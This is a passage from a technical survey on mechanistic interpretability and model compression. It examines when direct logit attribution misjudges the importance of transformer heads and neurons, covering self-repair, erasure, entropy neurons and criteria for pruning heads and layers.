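A head can also have a small total effect and still contribute substantially to the logit difference. The heads removed from Pythia-410M supplied about 0.8 of a logit difference of roughly 4.3, yet the model did slightly better without them, so they were redundant. McGrath and colleagues go further and argue that important components are more likely than others to be robust to ablation.

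Repair is a much weaker reason to think that components with small direct contributions can be removed safely. All of these studies define repair as the recovery of a lost *direct* effect, so a head that works only through later heads has almost nothing to recover by this measure. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired at all. If this holds more widely, some of the heads ranked lowest by DLA are also among those with the least backup.

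### Does ablation create the compensation?

Ablated activations never occur in training, so a model's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but became more cautious after finding that some of the repair was a by-product of normalisation. Zero ablation changes the size of the residual stream most, so they recommend avoiding it or freezing LayerNorm during the ablation.

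Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the usual ablations also differ in how strongly they disturb the model, and that the experimenter doesn't control this difference. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a matching false one. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint, 2, favors neither answer. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement moves it past 1, the value for "false". Setting it to zero on the false statement moves it further from 3, the value for "true", which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it.

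To control the strength, Ahmad and colleagues moved the activation along a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the original value, 0 the midpoint and −1 the value on the paired statement. They then measured how much a later neuron, or another single direction in the weights, contributed to the verdict at each setting. Within this natural range the contribution was close to a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

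Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means they supported the verdict more as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted at $\lambda=1$, 0 and −1 predicted the results at $\lambda=\pm\tfrac12$ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

On this account, a compensating neuron opposes the main signal all the time, and an ablation removes that opposition, rather than the neuron switching on in response to damage. This undercuts the objection that compensation exists only under abnormal activations, but it also makes "repair" a misleading name. A neuron with $\text{own}=0.5$ and $\gamma=-0.5$ would contribute nothing in the intact model, because the two terms cancel at $\lambda=1$, but would contribute 0.5 at the midpoint, much like the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe.

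Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of compensation to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because replacing an activation with the one from a paired statement need not shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting a head often does. The straight-line result also rests mainly on one true-or-false task and on directions that the team chose because they write words related to truth. In GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same straight-line relationship, all with negative slopes.

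Evidence from undamaged models suggests that opposition is routine. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the team doubled the earlier layer's output in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output instead, most clearly in early layers.

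GPT-2 has well-documented backup heads but showed no such pattern, so correction between neighbouring layers can't explain all self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues also compared whole vectors rather than contributions to logits, and some of the reversed content may lie in directions that the unembedding barely uses.

Compensation also appears when the targeted heads stay active. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The objection also matters less for pruning a model than for explaining it, because the pruned model runs on the unusual activations, and any compensation they trigger is real for that model.

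### The choice of replacement value

Optimal ablation addresses the same problem. For a component $A$, Li and Janson define the least harmful constant as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction, $M_A(x,a)$ is the prediction with the component's output set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss between them. They start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. In theory, no replacement that ignores the current input can do better on average. Resampling, for instance, draws many different values, and the average loss over those values can't be lower than the loss at the best single value.

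On the Mary-and-John task, the choice of ablation method changed the ranking of the components as well as the size of the measured damage. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names and so keeps most of the context intact. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Two teams using different methods could therefore choose quite different heads to delete from the same model.

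Differences in baseline complicate any test of DLA. An uncentred direct contribution compares a component with zero, so it may disagree with mean or resample ablation because the baselines differ rather than because of anything later components do. Rushing and Nanda avoid this problem by subtracting the change in the head's direct effect under the same replacement. Optimal ablation leaves later components free to compensate, so a low score means that a well-chosen constant can replace the component while the rest of the model is in place. An engineer needs to know this before deleting that component alone.

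## Constructed cases where the direct contribution misleads

The effects of ablating components throughout a model combine the responses of later components with changes in the normalisation scale. Two lines of work study these causes separately. In one, later heads cancel most of an early head's large direct contribution. In the other, neurons with direct contributions close to zero still affect the model's predictions by changing the normalisation scale.

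### Erasure in GELU-4L

Janiak, Rager and colleagues examined the first case in *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*. They studied GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style transformer with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Neel Nanda had trained it on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code.

They describe erasure as a sequence of three steps. A component writes a vector to the residual stream, later components use it, and then another component reads it and writes its negative. To track how much of a vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$, they define the projection ratio:

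$$\text{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a head writes $b=(2,0)$ and the stream is later $(2,5)$. The ratio is 1 because all of $b$ is still there, and what the stream contains in other directions doesn't affect it. If another head then adds $(-1.8,0)$, the ratio falls to 0.1. The second head's output has a ratio of −0.9, which means it removed 90% of what the first head wrote.

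The team calculated these ratios for every component on 300 random samples of training text. The clearest case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2). Its output remained almost entirely in the residual stream until the end of layer 1, but the ratio dropped to 0.12 after the attention block in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that block consistently cancelled part of L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. The middle half of the values ranged from 70.0% to 112.8%, so the heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written and left a small vector in the opposite direction.

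Because opposite vectors alone don't prove that the later heads respond to L0H2, the team subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the layer-2 heads use to compute their values, and left the rest of the model's input unchanged. With this change, the ratio after the block was 0.91 instead of 0.12. Janiak and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on reading L0H2's output. In the altered run, the ratio fell again after layer 2, which suggests that later components erase some of the output when the layer-2 heads don't.

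### A contribution that ignores the prompt

To measure how erasure affects DLA, the team took 30 samples of training text and computed contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading L0H2. The contributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613. This means the erasing heads remove, on average, about 0.61 of each logit that DLA attributes to L0H2. Individual cases differ a lot, since the line explains only about half of the variance.

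The slope is smaller than one might expect from the 90.7% projection ratio, but the two measure different things. The ratio measures the erasing heads' whole output along L0H2's vector, while the slope measures only the part of that output that depends on L0H2, and only along the direction that separates the two candidate tokens.

The team then looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently align with L0H2's output. They chose four and, for each, wrote a prompt that made that token the model's top prediction.

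| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| "class MyClass:", then an indented "def" | "__" | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

DLA gives L0H2 a sizeable share of each logit difference. If the head's contribution towards "bottom" depended on the cupboard, it should disappear when the cupboard is removed from the head's input. The team replaced that input with 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and the contribution hardly changed. They ran the same test on the four other heads with the largest contributions on these prompts, and those contributions changed sharply.

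Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement test alone supports only the weaker conclusion that the contribution doesn't depend on the prompt's content. A constant preference for "bottom" over "top" would still affect the logits if nothing erased it. The projection ratios and the correlation are the evidence that later heads cancel most of this preference.

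An analyst can detect a constant contribution without looking for erasure. Subtracting the head's average output before projecting it would remove most of L0H2's apparent contribution on these four prompts. The analyst may need a separate average for each position, because the output could depend on position and replacement texts of equal length wouldn't reveal this. Subtracting the average wouldn't help with a head whose output varied with the prompt and was erased each time.

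### Removing the writer, the erasers or both

The experiments changed only what the erasing heads read from L0H2. They didn't measure the loss after deleting a head, so we have to infer what deletion would do. Suppose L0H2 contributes 1.00 to a logit difference and the erasing heads respond exactly as the fitted slope predicts.

| Removed | L0H2's contribution | Erasing response | Sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
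| Nothing | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 | |
| L0H2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.39 |
| The erasing response | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.61 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.39 |

DLA predicts that removing L0H2 will lower the logit difference by 1.00, but it falls by only 0.39 because the erasing response to the head disappears too. Copy suppression disappears in the same way when a name mover is removed.

The smaller fall doesn't make L0H2 redundant. Its output stays in the stream until layer 2, and the components in between may depend on it. Erasure would make sense for a vector that is useful early but interferes later. Removing the head could therefore do serious damage that neither its direct contribution nor the projection ratios would reveal.

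Removing the erasing heads alone would leave L0H2's vector in the residual stream, where it would raise the logits of "bottom", "State" and the other aligned tokens in every context. Layer 3 would also receive an input that was rare in training, although later components would probably erase part of the vector. An engineer also can't delete the erasing response without deleting six of the eight heads in the layer, which probably have other functions too.

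DLA could encourage this mistake. Whenever L0H2 appears to help the right answer, the erasing heads appear to hurt it, so an engineer who removes components with negative contributions might delete the erasing heads first. Testing the removal of L0H2 first would be safer. If the model does well without it, the engineer can recompute the other heads' contributions, which will no longer include the erasing response.

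Janiak and colleagues stress that they studied one head in one model. They recommend testing DLA results on varied prompts, especially prompts with different correct next tokens, because averaging can cancel spurious contributions. They also recommend activation patching to measure indirect effects. Patching matters more for pruning, because averaging would correct L0H2's exaggerated direct contribution but wouldn't show whether later layers need its output.

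### Signs of erasure in other models

In their 2024 survey, Ferrando and colleagues call the evidence from a small transformer convincing, but they present memory management as a hypothesis for language models in general. One sign of memory management is a neuron whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so that it writes the negative of what it reads.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports many such neurons in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. Almost all the neurons that were active on a very large share of tokens had this property, and most were in the first quarter of the network. The team says it doesn't fully understand the pattern. We can't tell from the weights alone whether a neuron cancels a particular head's output, part of the embedding or something else. The evidence from larger models is also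 indirect. Patrawala and colleagues saw layers partly reverse the previous layer's output in several model families, but they didn't trace this to individual heads or measure its effect on logits.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) tests more closely how much the direct path matters, using small two-layer transformers that sort lists. The experimenters let the second layer read the first MLP block's output as usual, but subtracted that output from the final stream just before normalisation. This removes the block's direct path to the logits and keeps its indirect ones. The experimenters then checked whether the top prediction stayed the same at every position of the sorted list.

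A separate test removed the first attention block's output from the residual stream after the first MLP block had read it. The paper calls the direct paths redundant, but lists at least five trained models as exceptions. When such a test succeeds, it shows that the model can do without a block's direct contribution, though the block may still be essential to the layers that read it. However, measuring only the top prediction would miss changes in confidence.

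### Neurons that write where the unembedding barely reads

Neurons like those in the second case also occur in ordinary language models. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one while examining neurons with unusually large weights, which they expected to be important because weight decay penalizes large weights during training. The neuron was in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model and had the fifteenth-largest weights of the model's 98,304 neurons, but its effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's.

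When Gurnee and colleagues forced the neuron's activation to larger values, the normalisation scale rose steeply and the model's output probability spread over more tokens, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Spreading probability this way raises entropy, so they called it an entropy neuron. A neuron in the previous layer wrote in almost the opposite direction and reduced entropy. They cautioned that forced activations don't show how a model uses a neuron on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy instead.

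Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how these neurons work. They applied a singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, which sorts the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and the amplification drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction. The last dozen or so directions form an effective null space, where a component can write a long vector without noticeably changing any logit. For a neuron with output weights $w$, they measured

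$$\rho=\frac{\lVert V_0^{\top}w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the weakest directions. A value of 1 means that the neuron writes only into the null space, and entropy neurons come close to this.

An entropy neuron can therefore raise the normalisation scale while its direct contribution stays close to zero, as head B does in the three-dimensional example. If it raises the scale by a third, every logit difference shrinks by a quarter. The order of the tokens stays the same, but their probabilities move closer together.

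### Ablation with the scale frozen and free

To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons in the last MLP block in two ways. In one run, LayerNorm recomputed its divisor after the ablation. In the other, they kept the original divisor, which is also what DLA assumes. If TE is the average absolute change in loss in the first run and DE the change in the second, the share that passes through the scale is

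$$1-\frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}.$$

They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 randomly chosen neurons, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the scale removed much of the entropy neurons' effect but made no significant difference for the random neurons. The share of the entropy neurons' effect that passed through the scale was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. They suggest that differences in architecture and training may explain this variation. Of two versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space.

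These percentages show how a neuron affects the loss, but not how much. They also come from absolute changes, which count improvements and damage alike. A neuron could have a share of 80% and still barely change the average loss.

Baroni and colleagues also tested the mechanism on their GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 medium, mean-ablating the top three entropy neurons lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the average loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same neurons still had large weights, but ablating them changed neither entropy nor loss. This strongly supports the claim that they work through the LayerNorm scale.

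The test also shows that DLA's error may matter little by one common standard. An engineer who accepts any removal that changes average loss by no more than 0.1% could delete all three neurons, but someone who needs reliable probabilities might not accept the change in entropy.

### Why accuracy and the logit difference can miss the damage

An example with two candidate tokens shows how these measures can disagree. Suppose a model without its entropy neuron always prefers one token by 4 logits, and the neuron reduces this gap to 3. The preferred token is right 95% of the time.

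| Measure | With the neuron | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the preferred token | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Average logit difference, right minus wrong | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Average loss | 0.199 | 0.218 |

Removing the neuron leaves accuracy unchanged and improves the average logit difference, but it raises the loss by about 10%. The loss falls by 0.03 on each correct prediction but rises by 0.97 on each wrong one, because the model now gives the right token a much lower probability. Removing the neuron would reduce the average loss only if the model were wrong less than about 3% of the time.

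Calibration shows the damage from removing the neuron most directly. A well-calibrated model is right about 95% of the time when it assigns a probability of 95%. The model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points with the neuron and by 3.2 percentage points without it.

The real neurons behave in much the same way. Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of neuron 11.2378, in the last layer of GPT-2 small, at its mean. This slightly reduced the loss on correct predictions and raised it sharply on some confident errors. After the token "Mes" in one text, for example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" with high confidence, and the neuron's activity limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern. Gains on the many correct predictions can offset much of the damage on the wrong ones, which helps explain why average loss may hardly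 change.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the text. When GPT-2 small processed a 100-token passage for the second time, suppressing neuron 11.2378 cut the entropy of its predictions by up to 70%. On shorter repetitions in natural text, the reduction was at most 20%. A test on text without repetition could therefore miss much of what this neuron does.

Earlier components can also influence confidence through entropy neurons. Neuron 11.2378 had an activation of about 9 on repeated passages, but this fell to roughly 4 when the team forced an induction head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token. DLA attributes almost nothing to the neuron, so it also misses this part of the head's effect on the output.

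Another group of neurons can look unimportant even though they affect the logits directly. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B that raise or lower each token's logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. For two tokens with frequencies $f$ and $f'$, such a neuron's contribution to the logit difference is approximately $k\ln(f/f')$, where $k$ depends on its activation. This is zero if the tokens are equally common. The effect is missed here because of the chosen pair of tokens, not the fixed scale, and projections onto the rest of the vocabulary would reveal it.

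### Finding these neurons before pruning

DLA can help find entropy neurons if the analyst also looks at the size of their weights. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) takes the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights, then selects the ten whose projections vary least across the vocabulary. The selected neurons overlapped heavily between base models and versions trained further, such as by instruction tuning, so they don't explain why the two kinds of model differ in confidence. An engineer should expect to find them in both.

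A more direct check is to subtract a neuron's output from the final residual stream, normalise again, and compute the loss. Baroni and colleagues did the same subtraction and normalisation for attention heads. For neurons in the last MLP block, the result is exact because no later block reads their output. The check also works for sets of neurons, whose combined effect on the normalisation scale needn't equal the sum of their separate effects.

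Even this check may not account for all of a model's confidence. Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 medium was overconfident, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues tried to reproduce the overconfidence of the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 small by ablating the top three entropy neurons in a fine-tuned model that still had LayerNorm. The entropies matched, but the losses still differed by about 2%, so removing the effect of these neurons can't be the whole explanation.

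## Pruning experiments

Pruning a model means permanently deleting components, often many at once, and testing what remains. This is a stricter test of redundancy than a single ablation, because it may remove a component along with others that could compensate for its loss. Researchers have used several criteria to choose what to delete, and most measure something that direct contributions don't capture.

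### Attention heads in 2019

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zero-ablated attention heads in an English-to-French translation model and in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, only eight significantly changed translation quality when removed alone, and four of those eight removals improved it.

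To remove many heads together, the team scored each one by

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\,c_h\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c_h}\right| ,$$

where $c_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the output shrank to zero and the loss responded linearly. The absolute value stops examples where the head helps from cancelling those where it hurts.

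The gradient runs back through all later components, so this score includes indirect effects. If we keep only the direct path to the logits at the final position and fix the normalisation scale, the product becomes

$$c_h\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c_h}=\sum_t p_t\,D_t(c_h)-D_y(c_h),$$

where $D_t(c_h)$ is the head's direct contribution to the logit of token $t$, $p_t$ is the token's probability and $y$ is the right token. DLA therefore supplies one part of the score, and the rest of the gradient adds an estimate of how later components respond. The estimate can still miss overlapping heads. In the earlier example where an MLP needs only one of two "choose Mary" signals, the gradient for both heads is zero.

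Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of this score, lowest first. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Deleting half of BERT's heads made it 17.5% faster on large batches but only 1.9% faster on single examples.

Ranking heads by the measured damage from single ablations took longer and worked less well. This is surprising, because an ablation measures the effect that the gradient only estimates. One likely reason is that the team measured damage by translation quality and accuracy, which barely change when the model's predictions change slightly. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports a similar result for BERT, where pruning heads by the paper's attribution score worked much better than pruning them by the change in accuracy, and about as well as pruning them by the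 gradient score.

Elena Voita and colleagues, also in 2019, used training to determine which heads to remove from a translation model. *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text* (2020), a survey, describes their method. Each head gets a random gate that can switch it off, and the training loss includes a penalty that approximates the number of open gates. A head therefore stays on only if it lowers the loss by more than the penalty for keeping it. The method can handle two heads that do the same work, because once one gate closes, the other head becomes more valuable.

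### Direct contributions in CLIP's image encoder

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) came closer to testing whether direct contributions can identify redundant components. CLIP uses one network to turn images into vectors and another to turn texts into vectors in the same space. It classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with those of descriptions such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picking the most similar.

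The image encoder is a transformer. It cuts the image into patches, gives each patch a position in the residual stream, and adds an extra position called the class token, where it reads out the result. Leaving out normalisation, the image's vector is

$$M(I)=P\,z_0+\sum_l P\,a^l+\sum_l P\,m^l ,$$

where $z_0$ is the initial class token, $a^l$ and $m^l$ are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer $l$ write at that position, and $P$ is a projection matrix. The dot product of one term with a description's vector gives that block's direct contribution to the class's score. The description plays the same role as an unembedding column in a language model.

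Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all the MLP terms in this sum with their averages over the ImageNet validation images, then measured the model's classification accuracy.

| CLIP model | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy with averaged MLP terms | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

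They then averaged the attention terms, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. Accuracy hardly changed until the last four layers, where it fell drastically. In a further test on ViT-L-14, they averaged everything except the last four attention terms and also reduced the output of each remaining head to 60 directions that correspond to text descriptions. This model has 24 layers, so 44 of its 48 attention and MLP blocks contributed only a constant to the final sum. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points, to 72.77%.

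However, the experiment removed only direct contributions. All the blocks still ran, and later blocks still received the normal outputs of earlier ones, so the last four attention layers could use everything the earlier layers had computed about the image. Most of that computation probably happens at the patch positions, and the sum doesn't include anything written there. Deleting the 44 blocks would leave the last four attention layers to classify the image from almost unprocessed patches.

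Gandelsman and colleagues state that they ignored indirect effects, and they don't claim that the blocks are removable. Their result shows that one can drop a block's term from the final sum if its direct contribution is small. Testing whether the model still works without the block would require deleting it and running the later layers again.

They also removed direct contributions that were large but harmful. The Waterbirds dataset places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, and CLIP often misclassifies a waterbird shown on land. The team replaced the direct contributions of heads that seemed to represent locations with their averages. In ViT-L-14, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same with ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five trials. A head's large contribution can evidently be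 a reason to remove it on one dataset, even if the head is useful on another.

### Attribution as a criterion for language models

No published study appears to have pruned a language model by DLA and compared the result with other pruning criteria. Some related methods use attribution. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) scores neurons by their contribution to the output tokens and deletes the lowest-scoring share in each layer. It reports better results than other methods in most cases. However, it also prunes neurons in an encoder, which affect the logits only through a separate decoder, so its score must measure something other than direct contribution to the logits.

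*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks one head at a time and measures the rise in loss on a set of calibration texts:

$$\Delta(h)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(\text{model without } h)-\mathcal{L}(\text{intact model})\big].$$

This is a total effect, so it includes the changes in normalisation and later components that DLA leaves out. In Mistral, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in the first six layers, where direct contributions are a poor guide to importance. In another model, most of the heads in layers 15 to 27 scored near zero.

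Masking one component at a time works less well for smaller components. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) couldn't localise importance to groups of fewer than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled out. It also used scores based on the answer token to prune models that write out their reasoning before answering. This destroyed the models' reasoning accuracy but barely changed their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token).

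That result is a reason for caution about pruning reasoning models by DLA, although the paper's scores may differ from DLA's. Scoring components only by their direct contributions to the final answer gives them no credit for producing the reasoning steps before it. A better test of DLA would score components on every token the model generates, delete the same share of components under each criterion, and include random deletion as a control.

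### Dropping layers that barely change the stream

Most recent work on layer dropping compares a layer's input with its output and does not use the unembedding. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) already did this, dropping layers whose input and output vectors had a high cosine similarity. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) use similarity to choose a block of consecutive layers to delete, then recover some of the lost performance with a little fine-tuning.

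He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, applied the idea to attention and MLP layers separately, without retraining. If $x$ is the residual stream before a layer and $c$ is what the layer adds, its score is

$$S=1-\cos(x,\,x+c).$$

Pruning removes the layers with the lowest scores first. When $c$ is at right angles to $x$, $S$ is about 0.005 if $c$ is a tenth as long as $x$ and 0.106 if it is half as long. A layer that only lengthens the residual stream vector, without changing its direction, scores zero.

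This measure covers every direction and every position, including those that DLA leaves out because the unembedding doesn't read them. It can therefore rank components quite differently from DLA. In the earlier three-dimensional example, head A contributes 0.693 directly to the logit difference and head B contributes nothing. If each head were the last to write, A would get a similarity score of 0.051 and B a score of 0.178. Here the similarity score gives the better ranking, because deleting B changes the logit difference more. But the score doesn't show whether a change is useful, harmful or irrelevant, or whether later layers depend on a small change.

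He and colleagues computed the scores once and deleted the chosen layers in a single step. The table gives average performance on four question-answering and language tasks for the Llama-3 models, and on eight for Llama-2-70B.

| Model | Layers removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8 of 32 attention layers | 67.6 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 of 32 attention layers | 67.6 | 55.4 |
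| Llama-3-70B | 32 of 80 attention layers | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 40 of 80 attention layers | 75.1 | 73.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32 of 80 attention layers | 73.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 16 of 80 MLP layers | 73.9 | 65.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32 of 80 MLP layers | 73.9 | 55.7 |

Removing half of Llama-3-70B's attention layers lowered its score by only 1.8 points. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this work, reports a 43.4% gain in speed. Removing attention layers also saves memory, since a model stores keys and values for earlier tokens in each of them. In one Llama-2-13B setup, dropping half of the attention layers cut this storage from 52 to 26 gigabytes.

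Pruning hurt the smaller Llama-3 model much more. Its score on these four tasks fell from 67.6 to 55.4. Random guessing would score about 31, so the model lost a third of its above-chance performance. On MMLU, the exam-style questions that Lieberum and colleagues used with Chinchilla, its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 38.2%.

Whether layers seem redundant also depends on the task used to test them. Removing 16 MLP layers from Llama-2-70B slightly raised its score on MMLU, from 68.5% to 69.1%, but lowered its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 83.8% to 53.6%.

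Some of these removals might succeed under almost any criterion. *ElastiFormer* (2024) reports that removing a few randomly chosen attention heads or MLP layers from Gemma 2 had a negligible effect. As more were removed, performance fell faster for MLP layers than for heads, and it fell at different rates on mathematics problems and programming tasks. A test can therefore show that a pruning criterion is useful only if it removes enough components that choosing them at random would hurt performance.

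### Why attention layers are easier to drop

He et al. give three reasons why attention layers change the stream so little. The first is that the layers' outputs are small compared with the stream they are added to, which keeps $S$ low whatever direction the outputs point in.

The second is over-smoothing, which means that the vectors at different positions have become similar. Write the value vector at position $j$ as $v_j=\bar v+\varepsilon_j$, where $\bar v$ is what all positions share and $\varepsilon_j$ is what is particular to one. Attention weights sum to one, so a head computes

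$$\sum_j \alpha_j v_j=\bar v+\sum_j\alpha_j\varepsilon_j .$$

If the $\varepsilon_j$ are small, it hardly matters where the head attends. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) also cites over-smoothing and attention collapse as reasons attention may add little in deeper layers.

The third reason is sparse attention, where a head puts most of its weight on very few positions. Many inactive heads put most of it on the first token of the text. Softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no position is relevant. Elhage and colleagues saw this in induction heads, which attended to the first token when the text contained no earlier match.

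In a model that reads from left to right, the first position can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is the same for every text that begins with the same token. A head that puts all its attention weight on the first position therefore writes the same vector for each of those texts. Mean ablation of that head doesn't hurt performance on them, though zero ablation might.

Attention to the first token is therefore a useful sign that a head is idle on the texts tested, but it doesn't show that the model never needs that head. DLA has the same limitation, because a head's direct contribution (after subtracting its average) is close to zero whenever the head is idle.

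By contrast, He and colleagues found that dropping MLP layers severely impaired the model's ability to distinguish between tokens. This fits the way attention averages information from several positions, which tends to make their vectors more alike, while an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each position separately and can make similar vectors more distinct again.

Training doesn't fully explain the redundancy of attention layers, since He and colleagues also found it in randomly initialised models. They had checkpoints from throughout the training of MAP-Neo-7B, in which the scores of the MLP layers gradually rose while those of the attention layers changed much more slowly. A low similarity score may therefore partly reflect the architecture, not just training. Single heads seem to develop differently. In a small translation model, Michel and colleagues found that heads were about equally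 important in the first two passes through the training data, and that a large group of dispensable heads appeared only later.

### Why deeper layers are easier to drop

He and colleagues' method usually removed deeper layers first, apart from the last few. The residual sum suggests why. Suppose the embedding and every layer add vectors of equal length in unrelated directions. After $n$ such vectors, the stream is $\sqrt n$ times as long as any one of them, so the next layer gets a score of

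$$S=1-\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}} .$$

This is 0.106 for $n=4$ and 0.008 for $n=64$. The same output turns a long stream much less than a short one. Removing a deep layer also changes the input to fewer later layers, so small errors have less chance to grow.

The argument assumes that a layer's importance depends on how much it changes the direction of the residual stream, and the argument fails at the end of the network. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* found that the last layer of Llama-2 7B and 13B changed the stream more than any other layer did. Direct logit attribution also tends to work best at the last layer.

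For early layers, similarity has a clear advantage over direct contribution. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first raised perplexity almost imperceptibly, while the first was crucial. In MAP-Neo-7B, the first layer also had a much higher similarity score than the rest. Ranking by direct contribution could easily select early layers for removal, because in the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied, these layers had direct effects close to zero, but ablating them did great damage.

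### Comparing the logits before and after

Hu, Xu and Zhan (2026), in *Logits-Based Block Pruning with Affine Transformations for Large Language Models*, use a criterion that looks more like DLA, because it measures changes in the logits. They remove a whole block (an attention layer together with its MLP layer), run the rest of the model again, and compare the new logits $\hat z$ with the original logits $z$. The Logit Disruption Score of the block is

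$$\text{LDS}_k=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(K(z_n),\,K(\hat z_n)\big),$$

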